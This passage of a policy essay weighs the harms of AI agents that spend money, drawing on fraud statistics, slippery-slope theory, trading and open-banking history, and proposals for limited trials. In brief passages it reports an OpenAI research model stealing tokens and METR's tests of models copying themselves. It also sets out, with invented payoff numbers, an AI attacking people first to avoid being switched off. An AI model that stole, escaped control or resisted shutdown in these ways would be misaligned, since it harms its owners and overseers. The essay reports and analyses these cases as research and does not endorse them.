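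The evidence on job loss was also mixed. The same experts found no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in fields such as writing. According to Inside Privacy's summary, they thought at the time that agents complemented workers rather than replacing them. Even a little job loss would exceed the known losses from financial agents. Someone who earns $40,000 a year loses $20,000 in six months out of work, so 27 such people would lose about as much as Lobstar Wilde and AIXBT did together.

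### The case for low priority

Losses from financial agents have been tiny so far. Losses from AI-assisted crime reported to the FBI in a single year were about 1,650 times the two known agent losses combined. Even if the true agent total were 100 times the known one, it would be only about 6% of the FBI's figure.

However, almost anyone can be the target of a scam, and few people own a financial agent. Spread over about 340 million Americans, $893 million is roughly $2.60 each. If 200,000 people had financial agents, the two known losses would average about $2.70 per owner. Marino and Juels cite a 2024 estimate that as many as a million AI agents were already using blockchains, which would lower the average to 54 cents. Nobody has a reliable count of owners or of losses, so the risk to each owner could be well above or below the risk from scams.

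Another good reason to put serious mental health harms first is that nobody can undo a suicide, whereas a bank can refund £900. But this argument assumes that somebody does repay the money. In 2025 the FBI's recovery team tried to stop 3,900 thefts worth $1.16 billion, and banks froze 58% of that money, an amount equal to only about 3% of all losses reported that year. Quick reporting is essential to recovering money, and the owner of an unattended agent may not notice a bad payment for weeks.

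Losing money can also lead to harm that a refund would not repair. In 2025, an FBI operation contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, most of whom did not know they were being scammed, and referred 38 of them for suicide intervention. Those victims often stood to lose their savings or their home, so the figures are relevant to agents that can access a whole bank balance, but much less so to a small mistaken purchase.

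A third reason to give these harms low priority is that finance already has many regulators and police. Britain's National Economic Crime Centre coordinates public bodies and companies against fraud and illicit finance (National Crime Agency, *National Economic Crime Centre Annual Report 2025–26*). American prosecutors, the FBI and the Secret Service have a joint strike force against cryptocurrency investment scams. One more person working on ordinary fraud might therefore make little difference.

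The weakest part of this argument is its assumption that rules for banks also protect the owners of agents. Todd Phillips, in a 2024 brief for the Roosevelt Institute, cited a proposed American rule on brokers' use of AI as one sign that regulators were acting, but the Securities and Exchange Commission withdrew it in June 2025. The Financial Stability Board's practices don't cover households. Still, a customer disputing a payment can go to an ombudsman or a court that has handled thousands of similar cases, while someone harmed by a companion chatbot has no recourse as well established.

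### The case for high priority

AI shopping is spreading quickly. In one survey, 31% of consumers said they had used AI tools for online shopping and transactions, and another 23% said they would consider it (Apetrei, 2026, *Experian links AI adoption to rising fraud exposure in latest report*). At the British department store John Lewis, the share of searches from AI agents rose from 0.3% to 2.5% in a year, according to RUSI.

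If losses from financial agents grew fivefold every year, about as fast as British fraud reports naming AI have grown, they would pass the FBI's current figure of $893 million within five years. If they doubled each year, it would take almost 11 years.

Most people who shop with AI are not using financial agents. Asking a chatbot to compare kettles is very different from letting it pay for one, and only 17% of the people in Experian's survey were comfortable relying on AI for decisions about financial services. But a company that let its AI pay without the user's approval by default could create millions of financial agents before anyone had collected statistics on their losses.

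Another argument concerns people who cannot absorb a loss. Phillips was especially worried about individuals and small businesses whose agents deal with large financial firms and scammers, and who trust a developer's promise that the agent will act in their interests. If a household has £300 left before payday and its agent pays a £200 bill twice, a refund that arrives after the rent is due won't prevent a missed payment.

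So far there is little evidence that people in this position use financial agents. The owners in the best-known cases were cryptocurrency enthusiasts, and early users of a new financial product are probably richer than average. The FBI's figures for older people don't provide that evidence, because they cover losses to criminals who use AI rather than losses through an agent. The argument would become much stronger if phone makers or banks included agents in free products.

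Market-wide effects could outweigh everything else. Suppose agents could turn a bad day on the stock market into a crash that cost investors $1 trillion. If the chance were one in 1,000 each year, the expected loss would be $1 billion a year, slightly more than the FBI's figure for AI. If it were one in 100,000, the expected loss would be $10 million a year. Nobody has good evidence for choosing between these probabilities, so the ranking depends heavily on a guess.

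A $1 trillion fall in prices is also not $1 trillion of harm, because prices may recover, as they did in 2010, and people who buy near the bottom gain what the sellers lose. Customers would likewise gain from higher interest on deposits. The serious harm would come from consequences such as bank failures and job losses.

Finally, an agent can use money to cause other harms. Marino and Juels argue that the ability to use cryptocurrency should count as a dangerous capability in itself, because an agent can exchange cryptocurrency for almost anything. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes setting up a Bitcoin wallet in its tests of whether a model could copy itself and survive on its own.

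This argument assumes that a lack of money prevents these harms, which is doubtful. A criminal who directs an agent can usually pay for things without the agent's help, and an agent with harmful goals might steal, as OpenAI's research model did when it needed tokens. Keeping wallets away from honest owners' agents would stop neither the criminal nor the agent that steals. The argument is stronger for self-funding agents, which depend on their income to keep running.

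### Counting the same harm twice

Treating money as a means to other harms makes it easy to count damage twice. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write ransomware and a financial agent to rent the servers, and a hospital loses £1 million. If the attack needed both the code and the servers, preventing either would have saved the full £1 million. Listing that loss under both cyberattacks and financial agents would bring the total damage to £2 million.

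A total should therefore count the hospital's loss once. For setting priorities, a better measure is how much of the damage would disappear if agents couldn't make such payments. If the criminal would have paid for the servers personally in nine cases out of ten, stopping the agent saves an average of £100,000, and only that part of the £1 million loss should be attributed to financial agents.

Official statistics overlap in the same way. Most of the AI-related losses reported to the FBI also involved cryptocurrency, and many of the victims were over 60. Adding the FBI's totals for AI, cryptocurrency and older victims would count an older person's loss to an AI-generated cryptocurrency scam three times. Adding the Federal Trade Commission's figure of $15.9 billion for fraud in 2025, which Apetrei cites, could also count some losses twice, because a victim can report to both agencies.

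### How the weights change the ranking

The table scores four harms from 1 to 5, where a higher score is a reason for higher priority. The scores are rough judgements, and reasonable people could differ by a point on many of them. Financial agents get the top score for how much extra effort would help, because companies are still designing the payment protocols and default limits, and changing a design is easier before millions of people use it.

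| Criterion | Financial agents | AI-assisted fraud | AI-assisted cyberattacks | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present scale | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Growth | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Worst plausible case | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Difficulty of undoing the harm | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Harm to people least able to bear it | 2 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Neglect by others | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| What extra effort would achieve | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
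| **Total with equal weights** | 21 | 23 | 21 | 25 |
| **Total with triple weight on present scale, undoing the harm and who bears it** | 31 | 47 | 37 | 51 |
| **Total with triple weight on the other four criteria** | 53 | 45 | 47 | 49 |

Financial agents rank last by a wide margin for someone who cares most about lasting harm to vulnerable people today, but first for someone who cares most about the future and where extra help would be useful. They would lose first place if the score for extra effort fell from 5 to 3, because their total in that ranking would drop from 53 to 47, behind mental health. The case for high priority therefore depends heavily on whether early work on limits and defaults prevents later losses.

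Adding up scores also has a flaw, because a high score for extra effort can make up for very little preventable harm. A more direct method multiplies the harm by the share that the effort would prevent. Suppose $1 million could prevent either 0.2% of a year's AI-assisted fraud in the United States or half of a year's losses from financial agents. Based on the known figures, spending it on fraud would prevent about $1.8 million in losses, while spending it on agents would prevent only $270,000. Agents would become the better choice once their losses passed about $3.6 million a year, which is nearly seven times the known total but not much growth for a new product.

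The right ranking also depends on who is choosing. A police force deciding which victims to help this year should probably put AI-assisted fraud far ahead of losses caused by agents. An engineer setting the default spending limit for a popular shopping agent can do little about voice-cloning scams but might prevent thousands of losses with an afternoon's work.

### Where experts place these risks

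The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers eight risks in three groups, with no separate heading for financial agents. It places fraud under malicious use, along with cyberattacks. It places agents' mistakes under malfunctions, and warns that autonomous action makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure causes harm. The systemic risks group covers jobs and human autonomy but has no heading for financial markets. The lack of a separate heading is weak evidence that financial agents deserve low priority, because the report does not rank the eight risks, and its evidence cutoff came nine months before Meta launched Muse.

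*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a conference in May, updated an earlier list of research priorities partly because autonomous agents had become more capable and more widely used. It also cites growing misuse, so it supports research on agents in general more than research on agents that handle money.

Surveys give little direct guidance on how these harms rank. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers about their concern over a range of scenarios. False information, such as deepfakes, ranked highest, with 86% expressing substantial or extreme concern, but the scenarios did not include agents that handle money. The Federal Reserve's contacts often named AI as a risk to finance, but mainly for reasons other than trading agents.

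Incident databases are also a poor basis for ranking these harms, because they count events rather than damage. The public AI Incident Database counts the 2010 flash crash as one incident, and it can count a single deepfake as another. Because it relies largely on news reports, it would probably never include an agent that overpaid by 2% every day for a year.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Hugging Face, takes the strongest position. It compares the benefits and risks of agents at five levels of autonomy, and concludes that risks to people rise as users give up control and that full autonomy has no clear benefit. One of its examples is an agent connected to a bank account for convenient shopping, which could also drain the account. However, it treats physical safety as the greatest concern.

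Mitchell and colleagues propose banning fully autonomous agents, which they define as agents that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. The ban is a poor guide to which agents should hold money. Most shopping agents seem to belong one level below, where an agent chooses what to do and when but can use only the tools its developers provide. The ban would therefore not cover them, although an agent with an unlimited payment tool could empty an account without writing any code. It could also cover an agent that writes its own code but has only a £5 prepaid card.

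Their broader principle, that people should always be able to say "no", fits financial agents better. They support it with a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way and people found the error by checking other warning systems. A human check is worthwhile before a nuclear war. But someone who spent 30 seconds approving each of 1,000 data purchases, at a tenth of a cent each, would work for more than eight hours to protect one dollar. The owner can say "no" with much less effort by putting only a dollar in the agent's wallet.

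## Whether small deployments set a precedent for greater autonomy

An agent with a dollar in its wallet can lose only a dollar, but letting it spend that dollar might still cost more. If small deployments make it easier to give agents large sums later, then some of the later damage is a cost of the first step. The argument runs as follows:

1. Small deployments create infrastructure, habits, legal categories and firms that want to expand.
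2. These make the next extension of financial autonomy more likely.
3. Some later extension would be harmful, and people would reject it if they judged it afresh.
4. The first deployment therefore has a cost of its own, beyond the money its agents lose.

The size of that cost is roughly

(chance of the harmful extension with the first step − chance without it) × harm.

Suppose shopping agents with a £50 spending limit bring benefits worth £80 million, and a later extension of their autonomy would do £1 billion of damage. If allowing the limited agents raises the chance of that extension from 30% to 35%, the precedent adds £50 million of expected damage, and the agents are still worth having. If it raises the chance to 40%, the added expected damage is £100 million, which is more than the benefits.

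Agents might be given greater autonomy even without a particular deployment, so its importance as a precedent depends on how much it changes the chance of that happening. A small bank that refuses agents hardly changes the chance if its competitors accept them, but a company that chooses the default settings for hundreds of millions of phones could change it a lot.

### How one decision changes later ones

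In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the American law professor Eugene Volokh (2003) defines a slippery slope as any case where a decision you might like makes it materially more likely that other people will later take one you oppose. Arguments of this kind depend on whether those other people will draw the line where you would. Volokh thinks people miss this when they dismiss such arguments, as they often do, because anyone can draw a line between £50 and £5,000.

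Volokh's example is a plan to put police cameras on street lamps. Suppose 20% of voters oppose all cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition, and 60% want both. Of the people who want cameras, 30% think they cost too much, and a proposal needs about 55% support to pass. A plan for cameras with face recognition fails with 42%, but a plan for cameras alone passes with 56%. Once the city has paid for the cameras, the objection about cost disappears, and face recognition passes with 60%. The voters who wanted only cameras have helped bring about the result they most disliked, even though nobody has changed their mind about privacy.

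Lower costs are one of several mechanisms that Volokh separates. The table applies the most relevant ones to financial agents.

| Mechanism | How the first step helps the next | Example with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lower costs | It pays for equipment or experience that the next step needs | A bank that has built credentials for a £50 limit can allow £5,000 by changing a number |
| Changed attitudes | People take an existing rule as evidence that the rule is sound | Customers assume that a bank would not allow agents if they were unsafe |
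| A new middle option | A proposal looks moderate beside a more extreme one | £500 seems modest when the menu also offers £5,000 |
| Tolerance of small changes | Each change is too small to be worth a fight | The default limit rises a little with every update |
| Political power | It creates a group that gains from expansion | Agent makers and their users lobby for access to bank accounts |
| Momentum | A victory makes a movement look strong | Other banks give in after one large bank opens its accounts |
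| Wrong evaluation | People misread the results of the first step | A clean record with small payments persuades a firm to allow large ones |

If people tolerate small changes, a limit can rise a long way. A default limit of £50 that rose by 20% every three months would pass £5,000 in six and a half years, although no single increase would make the news. There is also experimental evidence that people favour an option more when it is the middle one. In a study that Volokh describes, participants split evenly between a cheap camera and a mid-range one, but when the researchers added an expensive model, participants preferred the mid-range camera to the cheap one by more than two and a half to one.

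Volokh wrote about voters, legislators and judges, but companies and their customers will make most decisions about agents' limits. A company can change a default without majority public support. This probably makes it easier to extend agents' autonomy where doing so adds little expense, but it also weakens the political mechanisms, because a company can reverse its decision as quickly as it made it.

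The 1999 rules on "electronic agents" in American contract law now cover language models that negotiate prices, although no one made a new decision to include them.

### Lock-in, and what it does not explain

Path dependence also helps explain why early choices are hard to undo. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) illustrates it with an urn that contains one red ball and one black one. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The final share of red balls could be almost anything, and the first few draws influence it far more than later ones.

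The economist W. Brian Arthur identified four conditions that make a technology behave like the urn, and agent payments seem to meet them all. Set-up costs are high, because shops have to build checkouts that agents can use. Developers get better at the protocol they already know. A wallet becomes more useful as more shops accept it, and nobody wants to build on a protocol they expect to disappear.

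Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed that when technologies become more valuable as more people adopt them, chance events can lock an economy into one that is not necessarily the best. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, gives one of Arthur's examples. Technology A is worth 10 to its first user, and its value rises by 1 for every ten people who adopt it. Technology B starts at 4 but rises by 3. After 90 adoptions, A is worth 19, whereas B would have been worth 31 with as many users. But people choose one at a time, and B is worth only 4 until someone adopts it, so everyone chooses A. A payment system with good dispute procedures could be in B's position if the procedures are a nuisance until most banks and shops have joined.

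Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that the owner of B could profit by paying people to start using it. In this example the subsidy would be small. If B's value rises evenly, the owner would have to pay the first 20 users a total of 63 to choose it over A, and could recover that from later users. Puffert replied that people often cannot tell in advance which technology will turn out better, which is certainly true of agent payments in 2026. The owner of a safer protocol also cannot charge everyone who benefits from it, such as a supplier whose invoices fraudsters no longer imitate.

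Pierson argues that political choices are even harder to reverse than commercial ones, because politicians have short time horizons and most institutions favour the status quo. Mistakes in laws about agents could therefore last longer than mistakes in commercial products.

However, path dependence is a poor reason to expect the first defaults to loosen, because it tends to keep early choices in place. Puffert's main case is the standard railway gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches, which the engineer George Stephenson copied from tramways for horse-drawn coal carts. Over half of the world's railways still use it, although most engineers have preferred something wider. The gauge spread without getting wider. In the same way, a rule that a human must approve any transaction over £50 could last for decades if banks, shops and insurers designed their systems around it. This persistence is a good reason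 to choose the first defaults carefully.

### Algorithmic trading

In 1976 the New York Stock Exchange began sending small orders electronically to its trading floor, where people still carried them out. Later versions of the system accepted much larger orders, and by the mid-1980s firms were using it to sell whole baskets of shares at once. Computer-driven selling, on a scale that nobody had ever decided to allow, then contributed to the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6% in a day.

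This history supports the first two premises, because a system for small orders made everything that followed easier. But limits on automated trading grew too. In 1988 the exchange began barring some computerised trades from the system on days when prices moved sharply, and the first circuit breakers appeared. In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission required brokers to check orders automatically before they reached an exchange, because some brokers had been letting fast traders send orders under the broker's name with no checks. European rules that took effect in 2018 require firms to test their algorithms and to be able to cancel all their orders at once.

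These limits mostly came late. The rule on checking orders came 34 years after the first electronic orders, and inadequate controls still led to Knight Capital's disaster less than two years later. The New York exchange dropped its restriction on computerised trades in 2007, having decided that it mattered less than in the 1980s.

The third premise is weaker. Investors in 1976 might well have rejected trading by machines at speeds nobody can follow, but it is not clear that they would have been right. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld found in 2011 that algorithmic trading had narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices for large companies' shares, which saves investors a little on every trade. People who judge a change before living with it are not biased by habit, but they also lack what experience would have taught them about it.

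### From shared passwords to open banking

In the late 1990s, companies began asking people for their online banking passwords so that software could log in and collect their balances on one page. Banks disliked this for much the same reasons they now dislike AI agents. In Germany, the company Sofort went further and used customers' logins to pay for their online shopping. German banks' terms forbade customers to share their login details this way, but in 2016 the country's competition authority ruled that those terms unlawfully restricted competition.

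By then the European Union had decided to license such companies. A 2015 directive gave them a legal category, a right of access to accounts, and duties. It also required member states to let companies that were already offering these services before 12 January 2016 continue during the changeover. This supports the precedent argument quite strongly. A practice that the banks prohibited gained users and firms with an interest in keeping it, and the law then accommodated them. Access also expanded from reading balances to making payments.

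But the law also replaced the practice with a safer one, in which licensed companies have to identify themselves to the bank and use a secure connection. The rules also set out who refunds an unauthorised payment. Outside software ended up with more access but less freedom to misuse it. People who make the precedent argument tend to treat wider access and tighter limits as opposites.

The same technology had a different result in the United States. American companies collected data through shared passwords for about as long, but no federal rule gave customers a right to share their data until 2024. Banks challenged the rule in court the day it appeared, and the agency that wrote it began reconsidering it the next year. Similar early use led to licensed payments on one continent but only to a contested rule on another after 25 years, so small deployments are not a very reliable predictor of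 greater autonomy.

Both histories are also unrepresentative, because people remember the small steps that led to larger ones. Standing orders have paid bills for generations without being given any discretion. Some printers have reordered their own ink since the 2010s, but their owners have not let them buy anything else. Volokh admits that the theory needs case studies in which a slippery slope looked plausible but did not occur.

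### Will the banks' retreat last?

Large American banks stopped outside agents from moving customers' money in October 2026, within weeks of Muse's launch, which showed that the expansion of agents' autonomy can be stopped. This was easier because few people yet depended on agents to make payments. According to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026), the brokerage Charles Schwab was blocking Muse dozens of times a week. A firm blocking a million payments a week would face far more pressure to give in.

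The banks have left themselves room to change course. PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* (2026) describes JPMorgan Chase as refusing "unvetted" agents, which suggests that the bank could accept vetted ones. Bank of America is writing liability rules together with agent developers. JPMorgan and Schwab are introducing their own tools, so they object mainly to other companies' automation. Several executives told Mills that banks need to find a middle ground because customers will want to use agents. Most banks already allow agents read-only access or are moving towards it, and this first step was easier because banks had already created that kind of access for budgeting apps such as Quicken.

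Elsewhere, companies continued to give agents more autonomy. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) reports that Ant International introduced a business account in September that agents can use to move money within set permissions. With cryptocurrency, there is no bank that could refuse to serve an agent.

Weak demand may slow the move to greater autonomy more than banks do. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Start Paying Invoices Inside Supplier Portals* (2026) found that small businesses were more interested in using AI to track their bills than to pay them. Consumers also want an agent to ask permission before completing a purchase, even though 37% of heavy AI users already treat AI as their main tool for managing money.

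The complete refusal will probably end within a few years. The most likely replacement seems to be something like European open banking, with approved agents, secure connections and an agreement about who pays for errors. Whether that would count as slipping depends on the conditions. An approved agent with a low limit, whose maker pays for its mistakes, would be safer than the agents that already log in with their users' passwords.

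### The case for limited trials

Many people would object to the precedent argument because small trials show where the limits on autonomy should be. When Anthropic had an AI run a shop in its office, the shop lost some money on metal cubes, and the company learned that compulsory price checks helped while adding a second AI as manager mostly did not. The company could not have worked that out in advance. If cautious firms refuse to run small trials, the first evidence will come from careless firms.

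Volokh accepts that refusing good first steps means losing their benefits, but argues that learning can itself be a slippery slope. A government that runs a modest programme learns how to run a larger one, which is a problem for people who oppose the larger one on principle. Someone who thinks software should never control a family's savings therefore has a reason to oppose even a successful trial. That reason doesn't apply to people who object only because agents are unsafe, since a trial that made agents safe would remove their objection. Most worries about financial agents are about safety, so a lot depends on whether trials produce good evidence.

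### What 10,000 good payments prove

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 payments without a single failure, and its owner wants to let it make a million a day. If each payment has the same independent chance *p* of failing, the chance of a clean record is

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

The chance of seeing no failures is 5% when the failure rate *p* is about 0.03%. The record therefore rules out higher rates at the 95% confidence level, but it is compatible with a rate of 0.03%, which would mean 300 failures a day at the new volume. In general, *n* trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to roughly 3/*n*.

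The true rate is probably lower. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule of thumb for estimating the chance of something that has not happened yet, gives about 1 in 10,000, or 100 failures a day. But to be confident of no more than one failure a day, the owner would need three million payments without a failure, which would take a small firm that makes 600 payments a month more than 400 years.

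Payments are also not independent. If an agent makes 20 payments a day and a fault would affect the whole day's batch, 10,000 payments amount to only 500 trials. The upper limit on the fault rate is then 0.6% of days, or about two days of faulty payments a year.

Advertisements make agents look more reliable than they are because they feature the firms with clean records. If 20 firms each made 10,000 payments with an agent that fails 0.03% of the time, about one firm would have no failures by chance.

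More data of the same kind would fix some of these problems, but it would not show how the agent handles larger sums. An agent that buys stationery well has had no practice at judging whether a £40,000 invoice is genuine. An agent's record also applies only to the version of the model that produced it, because an update can change what the agent buys.

A record of small payments is weak evidence of how attackers will respond to larger ones. Suppose a trick costs £2,000 to develop, reaches 1,000 agents and works on 1% of them. If each agent holds £50, the trick brings in £500, less than it cost to develop. If each holds £5,000, it brings in £50,000. The agents could have a clean record at £50 only because no competent thief had tried to steal from them.

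People can draw the wrong lesson from a small deployment, which Volokh calls erroneous evaluation. Volokh expects this when an experiment's benefits are easier to see than its drawbacks, and when the people judging the results want it to succeed. Both conditions apply to financial agents. For example, a user is more likely to notice an hour saved than a 2% overpayment, and the company that publishes the results usually also sells the agent.

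### Agents that own property

Agents now spend money that legally belongs to somebody else. The furthest extension of their autonomy would be to let them own money themselves. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that the law should eventually allow this, to protect humans rather than to benefit the AI. They mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is human-level AI that pursues long-term goals by itself. They expect such systems to have goals that people do not want, which would put AI and humans in competition and could lead to violence.

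The danger comes partly from mutual fear. An AI that expects people to switch it off has a reason to attack first, and people who realise this have a reason to switch it off sooner. A promise to leave the AI alone may not help, because the AI would have little reason to believe it. In a summary for the research institute LawAI, Salib and Goldstein propose giving such systems the right to make contracts, hold property and bring some claims for damages, as companies and states can. Both sides would then gain from trade and lose those gains by fighting.

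Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose trade is worth 3 a year to the AI, and a successful attack would bring it 10 once and nothing afterwards. If the AI values each year at 90% of the one before, continuing to trade is worth

3 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 30,

so it keeps the peace. It would attack if it valued each year at less than 70% of the one before. It would also attack if the gains from trade fell below 1 a year, which could happen if people no longer had much to offer. Property is essential to the scheme, because an AI gains nothing from a contract if its owner can take the payment.

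Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose influence over the economy without any AI rebelling. In their view, the economy serves human wants largely because it needs human workers, who then spend their wages, and that link weakens if AI does the work. They expect companies that keep close human control over spending to lose out to those that hand decisions to faster AI systems, and some systems may even "effectively own themselves".

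Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative loss of power from an absolute one. Suppose AI systems own 1% of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 10% a year while human wealth grows by 3%. After 70 years the two would be equal. People would by then be nearly eight times as rich, so most might see no problem, but they would control only half of what the economy produces. The loss becomes absolute if AI systems then outbid people for land and energy, and ordinary people can no longer afford necessities.

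These two arguments conflict less than they appear to, because property rights could keep the peace for decades while human influence shrank, but they disagree about what to do in the meantime. Refusing to let AI own anything would not address Kulveit and colleagues' concern, since an agent that decides how a company spends its money has influence without owning anything. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress while people slowly lose power. The banks' retreat is a small example of how institutions can interrupt a trend when it starts to threaten them.

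Small changes to shopping agents are unlikely to lead to software owning property. A spending limit can rise gradually, but a legislature or court would have to decide that software can own things, and people would notice. Liability is a more plausible route. If agents caused many losses and victims had nobody to sue, lawmakers might find it convenient to treat an agent as a legal person with its own assets. This resembles another of Volokh's mechanisms, in which people support a further step because the existing rules are hard to enforce. Legal personhood could also let owners escape responsibility. If an agent that owned £200 caused a £5,000 loss, the victim would be left £4,800 short.

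### Commitments that would weaken the precedent

A trial with an expiry date ends unless its supporters win the argument for continuing it, so opponents don't have to win an argument against everyone who has come to rely on it. But renewal can become a formality. The US Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

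Expiry dates therefore work better with criteria that people fix in advance. Volokh suggests that opponents of a larger step should insist on a sound evaluation while the smaller one is still under debate, because that is when they have the most bargaining power. For financial agents, a rule might read like this:

- Agents may spend up to £50 a day until 31 December 2027, when the permission ends unless the regulator renews it.
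- The regulator may raise the limit to £500 only if an independent tester is 95% confident that fewer than one payment in 100,000 goes wrong.
- Before any increase, hired attackers must have failed to empty test wallets that each hold £500, and must have been able to keep whatever they took.

The second condition would require 300,000 payments without a failure, which 1,000 users making one payment a day could produce in 300 days. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 474,000 payments. The third condition tests how the agent withstands attackers who stand to gain more, which a record of small payments cannot show. It does this by offering attackers the larger sum before customers' money is at risk.

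Designers can also make it more expensive to give agents more autonomy later. Volokh mentions that a city could buy cameras that don't work with face recognition. Similarly, a bank could issue agents credentials with a fixed £50 limit, so that raising the limit would require new credentials. This is somewhat less convenient, and a determined bank could still pay to replace them.

Keeping staff who know how to pay suppliers without the AI agent would help a firm end a trial quickly. A firm that has dismissed those staff may be unable to pay its suppliers if a regulator withdraws permission for the agent.

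A company's own promise is the weakest of these commitments, because the company can rewrite it when a competitor raises its limits. A condition in a licence or a contract with the bank is harder to change. Any permission that might expire in a year or two will discourage some companies from building products around it. That is a drawback if agents turn out to be safe, but it also makes the permission easier to end, because companies that have invested less will fight less hard to keep it.
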